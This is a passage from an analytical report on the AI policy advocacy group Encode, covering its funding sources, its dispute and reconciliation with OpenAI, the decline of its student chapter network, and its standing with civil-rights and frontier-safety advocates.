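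OpenAI also faced criticism from its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that speaking out might put his whole career at risk, but that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but said the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Revanur remembers a lot of support from other OpenAI employees.

### Who pays for Encode?

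In 2023 Encode Justice operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established organization that accepts donations for a smaller group and handles its legal and financial paperwork. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, identifies the sponsor as Future Incubator, a joint programme of the left-wing group March On and its youth-led Future Coalition. A sponsored project usually files no tax return of its own, so outsiders can't easily see its income. By 2025 Encode was receiving grants directly, as Encode AI Corporation. US charities must publish their finances but usually not their donors' names, so Kwon's complaint about incomplete disclosure would apply to most of them.

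The funders that Encode and InfluenceWatch name fall into three broad types:

| Type | Funder | Amount and date, where published |
|---|---|---|
| Youth and civic | We Are Family Foundation | $5,000, by 2021 |
| | America's Promise Alliance | |
| | Princeton Prize in Race Relations | |
| | Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | |
| Technology, justice and general philanthropy | Omidyar Network | Main early funder, by 2023; no amount |
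| | Archewell Foundation | |
| | Heising-Simons Foundation | |
| Frontier safety | Future of Life Institute | $250,000, February 2025 |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $516,000, 2025 |

The Omidyar Network is eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organization, and the Archewell Foundation belongs to Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Frontier-safety funders account for 99% of the dollars in the table, but their share of Encode's income is smaller, because the table is missing most of the other funders' amounts.

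Both large grants are for general support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Encode can therefore spend the money on any of its work, such as an audit bill or a campaign against deepfakes. A donor who gives general support has less say over individual projects than one who pays for a particular campaign, but can still decline to renew the grant.

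The $516,000 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Evaluators in three tracks estimated how useful a grant to each applicant would be. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. Encode's total includes $234,000 awarded before the evaluators had finished.

Nearly all of it, $504,000, came from the Freedom Track, and none came from the Fairness Track, although evaluators in every track could consider Encode. That is consistent with Encode's newer money coming from people worried about catastrophe. It doesn't show that the Fairness Track's evaluators thought poorly of Encode's work against discrimination, since they recommended only $1.8 million in total and may have thought other groups needed the money more.

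Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi and fiercely defended Encode over the subpoenas, was one of the three Freedom Track evaluators. The fund does not publish how each evaluator rated Encode. Mowshowitz's blog is useful for the text of the requests and replies, but he was not a neutral judge of the dispute.

### Musk's old gifts

Musk has an indirect link to Encode through the Future of Life Institute. He gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Reuters, reporting on that letter, described the institute as funded primarily by his foundation. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's 2015 gift.

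That makes Musk a past donor to one of Encode's donors. To control Encode through that gift, Musk would have needed some influence over how the institute spent its money ten years later, and the institute would have needed to use its grant to direct Encode. There is no public evidence of either. OpenAI subpoenaed the institute and its president, Max Tegmark, evidently to look for such a connection.

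Encode's actions also suggest that it was not working for Musk. It supported only one of his four requests in court, and not the one that mattered most to xAI. Encode helped organize the defence of state AI laws against Congress, while xAI sued to block Colorado's. Musk did endorse SB 1047, but that bill would also have applied to xAI's largest models.

### Do the donors choose Encode's positions?

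O'Leary's suspicion about competitors was closer to the truth for Tallinn than for Musk. In 2021, Tallinn led a large investment round in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Encode says it does not accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies, but that rule does not exclude investors. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so Encode's two known frontier-safety funders are not fully independent of each other.

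As an investor in Anthropic, Tallinn could gain if OpenAI found it harder to restructure and raise money. But Encode's bills would be an odd way to protect that investment, because SB 53 and the Illinois audit law bind Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and in 2024 Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be weakened before it would support the bill. Tallinn has also funded work on catastrophic risk for many years, which explains the grants at least as well as his shares do.

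Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and AI firms, makes a broader accusation, describing a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". InfluenceWatch portrays Encode Justice as a left-wing project to impose "governance and censorship" on AI, and emphasizes its left-leaning funders. The two descriptions suggest different funders. InfluenceWatch's account is based on information from 2023 and does little to explain Encode's later work with conservative family groups, or its support for a deepfake law that President Trump signed.

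The dates mostly suggest that Encode's positions came before its funding, which is evidence that donors did not choose them. Revanur and 15 other teenagers campaigned against bail algorithms before they had any substantial funding. Encode Justice published its joint letter on catastrophic risk with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 and filed its brief against OpenAI's restructuring that December. Both of the large frontier-safety grants came in 2025.

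This order of events does not settle whether Encode was independent of its funders. Encode does not say when each donor first gave, so some may have made earlier grants. An advocacy group can also adopt a position to attract a donor, and by the end of 2024 Encode had worked with the Future of Life Institute for more than a year.

Donors can also shape a movement without giving anyone instructions. Suppose two youth groups each have three employees, and one works on bail software while the other works on frontier models. If a wealthy donor who cares about frontier models funds the second group, it can hire more people, while the first may have to close. Legislators will then hear mostly from the second group, though neither changed its views. At $150,000 per employee per year, the $766,000 would have paid Encode's three full-time staff for about 20 months. Even if nobody told Encode what to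 think, the money probably mattered a great deal to how much frontier work it could do.

Tallinn's 2025 grants also went to several of Encode's allies. The fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, and $150,000 for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which worked with Encode against OpenAI's restructuring. These groups may well have reached the same conclusions independently, but they share a donor who would probably have been less willing to fund them if they had reached different ones. A legislator who sees three of their names on a letter may assume they are unconnected. Economic Security California Action, the other co-sponsor of both bills, does not appear on the fund's 2025 list.

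### Making peace with OpenAI

Encode also published a conciliatory statement about the subpoenas. It criticized OpenAI for falling below the standards the company should hold itself to, but called it "reasonable" for OpenAI to have worried about collusion. It added that OpenAI wanted to be a force for good, that people criticized it "disproportionately" and that its success was critical to American dominance. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours, thought the statement looked like an intimidated group trying to appease a powerful company.

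Revanur said she had wanted the public to know about the incident without ruling out later cooperation. Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in Sacramento, Springfield, Albany and Washington, and needed to be able to talk to them. She believes that better relations since then and OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit bill in 2026 have proved her right.

OpenAI had other reasons to change course on audits. Its researchers were pressuring it, and Revanur herself mentioned the poor results of the company's earlier political strategy, which included its ties to Leading the Future. She thought being a "good faith" critic might have made companies more willing to listen. That is possible, but OpenAI might have backed the Illinois bill even if Encode had stayed angry.

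Qureshi's suspicion is hard to rule out, because Encode might have published the same statement whether it was frightened or patient. Its later actions are better evidence. Encode supported the Illinois audits before it could be sure that OpenAI would accept them, so although the subpoenas may have changed its tone, they did not make it drop a demand that OpenAI had fought the year before.

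## For whom can Encode claim to speak?

Encode can speak with most authority for frontier-safety advocates, who have given it lawyers, large grants and partners for its main bills. Its claim to speak for young people rested on a network of student chapters that it no longer mentions on its home page. Some chapters were working on policing and surveillance while the national office moved on to frontier AI. So when the network faded, Encode probably lost ties to algorithmic-justice groups as well as student members.

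### Who was a member?

Encode Justice started with 16 teenagers and eventually reported 1,300 students in *Our Chapters*. The published figures come from the group and from journalists who profiled it, including those at The Williams Record, the student newspaper of Revanur's first college, and The Hindu, an Indian daily.

| When | Number | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | Revanur and 15 volunteers | Metz |
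| 2021 | About 250 | Volunteers | Metz |
| Spring 2023 | 600 | Students | The Williams Record |
| September 2023 | 800 | Young members | TIME |
| Late 2023 | Close to 900 | "Active members", all in high school or college | The Hindu |
| May 2024 | 1,000 | Members, all under 25 | Revanur and colleagues |
| November 2025 | 1,300 | High school and college students | Encode |

These all look like the group's own counts, and at least one detail is doubtful. The Williams Record reported 600 students in 40 countries, while TIME reported 800 members in 30 countries a few months later. Encode Justice usually claimed members in 40 US states and 30 countries, so the Record may have confused states with countries.

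A student in North Carolina could join the local chapter by filling in a form. An undated recruitment sheet from Encode describes two kinds of volunteer for its international work. An "organizer" had to lead at least one policy report or memo about their country and run a minimum number of workshops. A "supporter" was a local contact who shared knowledge and feedback but did not have to lead anything. If the published totals included both kinds, a student who testified at the United Nations and one who answered an occasional message each counted as one member. The sheet lists the volunteers' duties but does not mention a vote on what Encode would support.

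Encode Justice described a network of more than 50 "autonomous" state, country and campus chapters, averaging about 20 students each. The chapters could choose their own campaigns, but national leaders could presumably choose theirs too, and a chapter that disliked SB 1047 had no obvious way to stop them from sponsoring it.

The group also claimed to have reached more than 20,000 students through workshops. That is a large audience for volunteers, but attending a presentation on biased algorithms did not mean that students had asked the group to represent them.

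### From youth movement to "small advocacy team"

Encode Justice became Encode in the second half of 2024. EFF still called it "Encode Justice" in June. By the end of the year, the group was calling itself Encode and "a youth-led organization" in its *Coalition Letter* on sexual deepfakes. The California State Assembly still named "Encode Justice" as a sponsor of SB 53 in September 2025.

Encode Justice once described its name as "a guiding philosophy", meaning that people must encode justice and safety into the technologies they build. The shorter name, Encode, mentions neither, though the group went on using "safe" much more than "justice".

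Encode kept its student chapters after dropping "Justice" from its name, and in November 2025 it was still inviting students to start one. But the career of Kashyap Rajesh, who had done much to build the chapter network, suggests that the network was already becoming less important. Rajesh told Boston University that he joined after facial recognition software misidentified him at his high school. He went on to oversee more than 40 chapters. In February 2025, Encode Justice's *Kashyap Rajesh* gave his title as vice president of global chapter programs. By November, Encode's *Kashyap Rajesh* gave it as vice president of public education.

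In March 2026, Encode still listed Rajesh and another student, Adrian Klaits, as directors. By May, it listed neither. By July, it had added two policy staff and an operations associate, and in August it introduced itself as "a small advocacy team" working for "the American people". That description excludes students in Egypt and South Korea, where the network once had chapters.

These dates are approximate because Encode was slow to update its website. In February 2025 it still described Rajesh as a high-school senior, when he must have been at Cornell University. The chapters may have declined earlier than the website suggests, and some may still be meeting, since they were autonomous and didn't need a national office to continue.

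### Why Encode gave up on volunteers

Revanur gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for the change. One was that Encode could get unpaid students to call their members of Congress or turn out in a particular state, but she found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". Keeping them motivated took more effort than it was worth.

Whether she is right depends on which outcomes count. Encode Justice had credited its network with contributing to local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. Twenty students can make an impression at a city council hearing, where there may be few other speakers and the council can vote the same evening. They can do little about a clause on companies' internal use of frontier models, which a lawyer has to negotiate with a senator's staff over several weeks. Volunteers were a poor fit for Encode's later work, but they may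 have been effective in its earlier local campaigns.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur, pointed out that the public is now very angry about AI, which might make this a better time for grassroots organizing than 2020 was. Revanur replied with her second reason, that people's views on AI are too varied, and often too vague, for her to say "I am the voice of the people". She would rather bring together groups that already have firm views on an issue and let them speak. She added that Encode's old structure had not entitled it to claim to speak for the people either.

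That is a notable concession from someone who had co-written two years earlier that a thousand members represented millions of young people, and it is the more defensible position. But the two reasons support different reforms. If the problem was that nobody could tell what young people thought, Encode could have surveyed its members or let them vote, then spoken for those 1,300 people with some confidence.

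In one sense Encode is still led by young people. Revanur, Gandhi and Billen were 19, 22 and 22 when they published AI 2030 in May 2024, so none of them is older than 25 now. In 2023 Revanur told The Williams Record that she would soon hand the group to someone younger, because it should stay "in the hands of a true young person". She is still president, and any successor would take over a professional lobbying group.

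### Does Encode know what young people want?

Journalists and signers often treated Encode Justice as the voice of a generation. Quach's June 2024 interview with Revanur and Billen ran under the headline "What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers". Neil Zhu Xiaohu, who runs an AI safety group in mainland China, told the South China Morning Post that he had signed AI 2030 partly because "Young people should be heard".

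A survey of young people would be a better guide to what they want than interviews with two activists. But according to The Up and Up, even the youth group Design It For Us worked with the think tank Data for Progress to poll likely voters of all ages when it was preparing its own AI platform in May 2024. A poll like that can show that AI rules are popular, but it can't show whether young people want the same rules as older people.

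A youth poll that asked only whether the government should regulate AI wouldn't settle the matter either, because nearly every position Encode has taken since 2020 would be consistent with a "yes". To learn whether Encode's priorities match young people's, a pollster would have to make respondents choose between policies such as audits of frontier models, limits on cameras in schools, and help for graduates who can't find a first job. AI 2030 addressed all three, but Encode has since put much more of its effort into audits of frontier models.

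Other youth organizations have supported Encode. Nine joined Encode Justice in its open letter of April 2023, and Voters of Tomorrow and Design It For Us signed AI 2030. The Young People's Alliance helped lead the fight against the ten-year moratorium, which took more work than signing. But Design It For Us also wrote a separate platform on AI, so it evidently still wanted to speak for itself while supporting Encode Justice.

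Encode has meanwhile moved from speaking as young people to speaking about them. In 2021, students testified about the cameras in their own schools. One of the three headings in Encode's *Our values and priorities* is "Keep kids and families safe online", and Revanur prefers bereaved mothers as witnesses. Revanur's brief for school districts on sexual deepfakes warns that boys as young as 13 are using the software. This work may help far more teenagers than the chapters did. But it gives Encode the same standing as any adult organization that works on child safety, although Encode's staff were in school more recently.

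### What the chapters did for algorithmic justice

In June 2024, while the national office campaigned for SB 1047, Encode Justice's North Carolina chapter was working on police surveillance. Its leader, Siri M, told EFF that the members were high-school and college students, mostly from the Raleigh and Durham area. They had lobbied the council of Cary, a nearby town, to pass the ACLU's model bill on police surveillance. Such laws usually require police to get a council's approval in public before they use a new surveillance tool. A police chief who wanted facial recognition cameras would have to explain their purpose, and residents could object before the town paid for them.

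The chapter had recruited allies for the bill, including Emancipate NC, which campaigns against mass incarceration, and the organizers of a local computer-security conference. It had also collected students' accounts of AI surveillance in their schools and hoped to campaign next on how surveillance affects immigrants. Siri did not say whether Cary had passed the bill.

The students had also lobbied the state legislature on social media addiction and young people's privacy, subjects closer to the national group's later work on child safety. SB 1047 did not come up. The national office and the chapter both pursued parts of Encode Justice's stated programme, but a supporter in Cary and a supporter in Sacramento could have had quite different ideas of its purpose.

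Other chapters had similar ties. EFF said it was "especially proud" to have the North Carolina, Oregon and Georgia chapters in the Electronic Frontier Alliance, its network of local groups. In August 2025, the Alliance's *Encode Justice GA* still described the Georgia students as "fighting for rights and justice", months after the national group had dropped "Justice" from its name.

Encode says its New York chapter worked on civil liberties with the New York Civil Liberties Union and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. It does not describe what the chapter and DAIR did together, so this may have been a single event. Even so, students could work with a leading critic of the Future of Life Institute while Encode's national leaders worked with that institute.

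These relationships meet some of the tests of credibility for a group with allies in two movements. EFF chose to ally with the chapters, and local organizations backed their campaign. But trust in drafting was mostly one-sided. The students in Cary relied on the ACLU's lawyers for their text, while no civil-rights organization in these partnerships let Encode write or negotiate a bill on its behalf.

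### What Encode now counts as its work

In August 2026, Encode's home page listed eight recent wins, all from late 2024 or later. Three were the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The other five were the defeat of the moratorium, the Take It Down Act, the improved terms of OpenAI's restructuring, the provision on nuclear weapons, and the Senate language on AI research at DARPA. None is mainly about discrimination, policing or surveillance.

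Two of Encode's campaigns might be called campaigns for algorithmic justice, but only by a stretch. Defeating the moratorium protected state laws against biased hiring and housing software as well as frontier laws. The Take It Down Act deals with a harm that falls almost entirely on women, who are the targets of 99% of pornographic deepfake videos, according to Revanur's brief. But Encode presents the moratorium campaign as a defence of states' rights and the Act as a law on "deepfake revenge porn".

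Sixteen months earlier, in April 2025, Encode had given a different list of its work. The four examples included testimony to state legislatures and city councils in favour of limits on facial recognition, and a series of AI workshops for underserved young people in Chicago. The later list shows which work Encode wants legislators and donors to notice, but it includes only wins, so Encode may have done some work on surveillance since April 2025 that failed or is still going on.

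Revanur has also changed how she describes the group's origins. In *About Me*, an older biography, she wrote that her activism centred on fair AI, "especially within the criminal justice system", and named pretrial risk-assessment tools. In July 2026, Encode wrote that she founded it on realizing that "strategic advocacy would be crucial to making AI go well". By her own account, when she founded it she doubted AI's abilities and wanted to stop a ballot measure on bail. The newer version makes Encode's start in 2020 sound like an early step toward its current work.

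The old organization, Encode Justice, included people who worked on bail and policing, and listed four members on the criminal-justice panel of its advisory council. Three of AI 2030's five writers also sat on the council, two on the democracy panel and one on the national-security panel. AI 2030 still has a separate section on discrimination.

In 2026, Jesse Rothman had the closest link of anyone at Encode to its first campaign. Rothman, a policy adviser, had directed a task force on AI at the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. He could probably explain a risk score to a legislator better than anyone else on the staff, but his job was to manage coalitions for AI safety legislation.

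### Which rights groups signed, and which stayed away?

Civil-rights leaders have joined Encode when discrimination was a substantial part of the agenda. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights signed AI 2030, which called for discrimination audits and a right to redress. The Leadership Conference, the AI Now Institute and DAIR also signed the November 2025 letter against preemption with Encode, though Demand Progress organized it.

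Civil-rights organizations have been much less involved in Encode's frontier campaigns. None signed the letter that Encode and Design It For Us sent Governor Newsom in support of SB 53, or the first letter against OpenAI's restructuring. Not signing is weak evidence of disapproval, since a group with three policy staff may skip a letter on frontier models because it has a housing case that week or because nobody asked it to sign. But their absence suggests that Encode could not count on these groups to support bills that offered them little.

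Outright objections from algorithmic-justice advocates are harder to attribute. The critics of the 2023 pause letter were not writing about Encode Justice, which had not yet begun its work with the Future of Life Institute. One could apply their argument to SB 53, but that would be a general criticism of frontier safety. One of those critics, Margaret Mitchell, later signed both AI 2030 and the OpenAI letter. Those who have attacked Encode by name, such as OpenAI's Jason Kwon and InfluenceWatch, were not speaking for algorithmic justice.

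Encode could win these groups' trust by supporting a federal civil-rights bill. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues in *AI Civil Rights Act* that companies' own tests for bias are not enough and that the law should require independent audits. It also wants the law to prevent harm, because people often don't know that software has harmed them until it is too late. Encode makes nearly the same case for auditing frontier models. Senator Ed Markey, one of the bill's sponsors, also championed Encode's provision on nuclear weapons, so Encode would not need an introduction to him.

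If Encode spent a legislative session on that bill, with its general counsel reviewing the text and its coalition staff collecting signatures, the work would do nothing about bioweapons or loss of control and would leave less time for a federal frontier law. Civil-rights groups would then have the most important kind of evidence, that Encode had sacrificed some of its other work for a cause that was mainly theirs.

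Civil-rights groups also can't know whether Encode would reject a strong frontier-safety law that harmed their interests. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act almost forced Encode to choose, but Revanur's general opposition to preemption doesn't show what it would have chosen.

### The staff who came from frontier safety

Some frontier-safety advocates have shown their confidence in Encode by going to work for it. Two of its ten staff members in July 2026, general counsel Nathan Calvin and senior policy counsel Brian McGrail, had come from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode. McGrail had also advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Calvin and Ben Snyder, a policy adviser, have backgrounds in biosecurity, a field concerned with one of the catastrophes that frontier-safety advocates fear most.

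Calvin's move is especially informative. According to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*, he had led the Fund's work with Senator Wiener and Encode on SB 1047. He had therefore seen how Encode's staff dealt with a hostile industry and a governor's veto before he decided to join them. Seve Christian, Encode's director of California policy, made a similar choice after serving as the lead legislative staffer for SB 53. Joining an organization is a greater commitment than signing a letter, because someone who misjudges an employer has to find another job.

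These hires and the donor that Encode shares with the Fund are reasons not to treat the two organizations' agreement on a bill as independent.

Encode gives the movement political skill. A researcher may know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen but not know which committee will amend the bill that requires the test. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that many people had written off this kind of advocacy after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but were now taking it seriously again. She still regards herself as "a bit of an outlier in AI safety circles", because she did not grow up on science fiction and was slow to accept that AI might be so dangerous.

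By most signs of credibility, frontier-safety advocates trust Encode a great deal. They have drafted bills with it, funded it and joined its staff. Encode has also accepted burdens for their cause, including OpenAI's subpoenas during the negotiations over SB 53. In 2023, accepting such burdens would have been striking evidence that an algorithmic-justice group took catastrophe seriously. It is weaker evidence now that Encode lists catastrophe as its first priority.

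### What frontier-safety advocates doubt

Qureshi's questions to Revanur are a good guide to the doubts within the movement, partly because 80,000 Hours shares many of its concerns. One doubt is that legislatures are slow, while many people who fear catastrophe think AI could become extremely dangerous within a few years. California took two sessions to pass SB 53, and Illinois's first outside audits do not start until January 2028. Someone who expects companies to lose control of a model that year may reasonably wonder whether the audits will come in time.

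Revanur answered that Encode wants to build political power as well as pass bills, and that in such uncertain conditions "if you do everything, you will win". A team of ten can't do everything, as she conceded in her remark about sequencing. Her answer about the new state offices was stronger, provided the states staff them with people who understand the models.

Another doubt is whether Encode favors easy wins. It has been working on whistleblower protection, which many AI company employees also want. Qureshi asked how it weighed such work against more controversial measures that might matter more, such as making companies pay for the harm their systems cause or restricting which models they can release. Revanur said even the word "liability" had been politically toxic in the fight over SB 1047, although the bill did not propose strict liability, which would make a company pay even if it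 had been careful.

She described a method that has worked better, in which Encode finds a practice that a couple of AI companies already follow voluntarily and tries to make it compulsory for all of them, as with the safety plans in SB 53. This can win allies inside the industry, but it can't produce a rule that every company dislikes. If the safest course were to delay a profitable model for a year, there might be no voluntary practice for Encode to copy.

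Revanur accepts that tougher measures may be necessary soon, perhaps by next year. She thinks a serious cyberattack might create the political will for them, though she would much prefer to build support without one. Encode risks spending years becoming known as the reasonable group that asks for modest measures, then having to persuade the same officials that those measures are no longer enough.

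### Can an advocate think clearly?

Revanur raised one of the doubts herself. She said an AI advocate has to practise two opposite habits of mind, those of a "soldier" and a "scout". A soldier persuades people, adjusts the message for each audience and keeps a coalition together. A scout tries to find out what is true, even when the answer is inconvenient. Getting good at one tends to weaken the other, and an advocate can master a message without asking whether she believes it.

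Her own history partly supports the worry. She was already an advocate when she dismissed her friends' arguments about how capable AI might become. She doesn't blame advocacy alone for this, and many people who never lobbied were just as wrong. She now tries to spend time with people whose only motive for disagreeing with her is accuracy.

Encode's public statements show both habits. In a July 2025 press release, it called itself "instrumental" in rallying opposition to the moratorium and said it had led five open letters representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. In the interview, Revanur was more careful and shared credit for the coalition. Frontier-safety advocates who want to know what Encode achieved would learn more by asking her than by reading the website.

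Encode also does not represent at all those frontier-safety advocates who signed the 2023 pause letter and still want AI companies to stop. It calls itself "pro-human pro-AI", and in its statement after the subpoenas it described OpenAI's success as critical to American dominance. Those advocates could not accept that position, although people who want safer companies to win the race, with the government checking their work, could.
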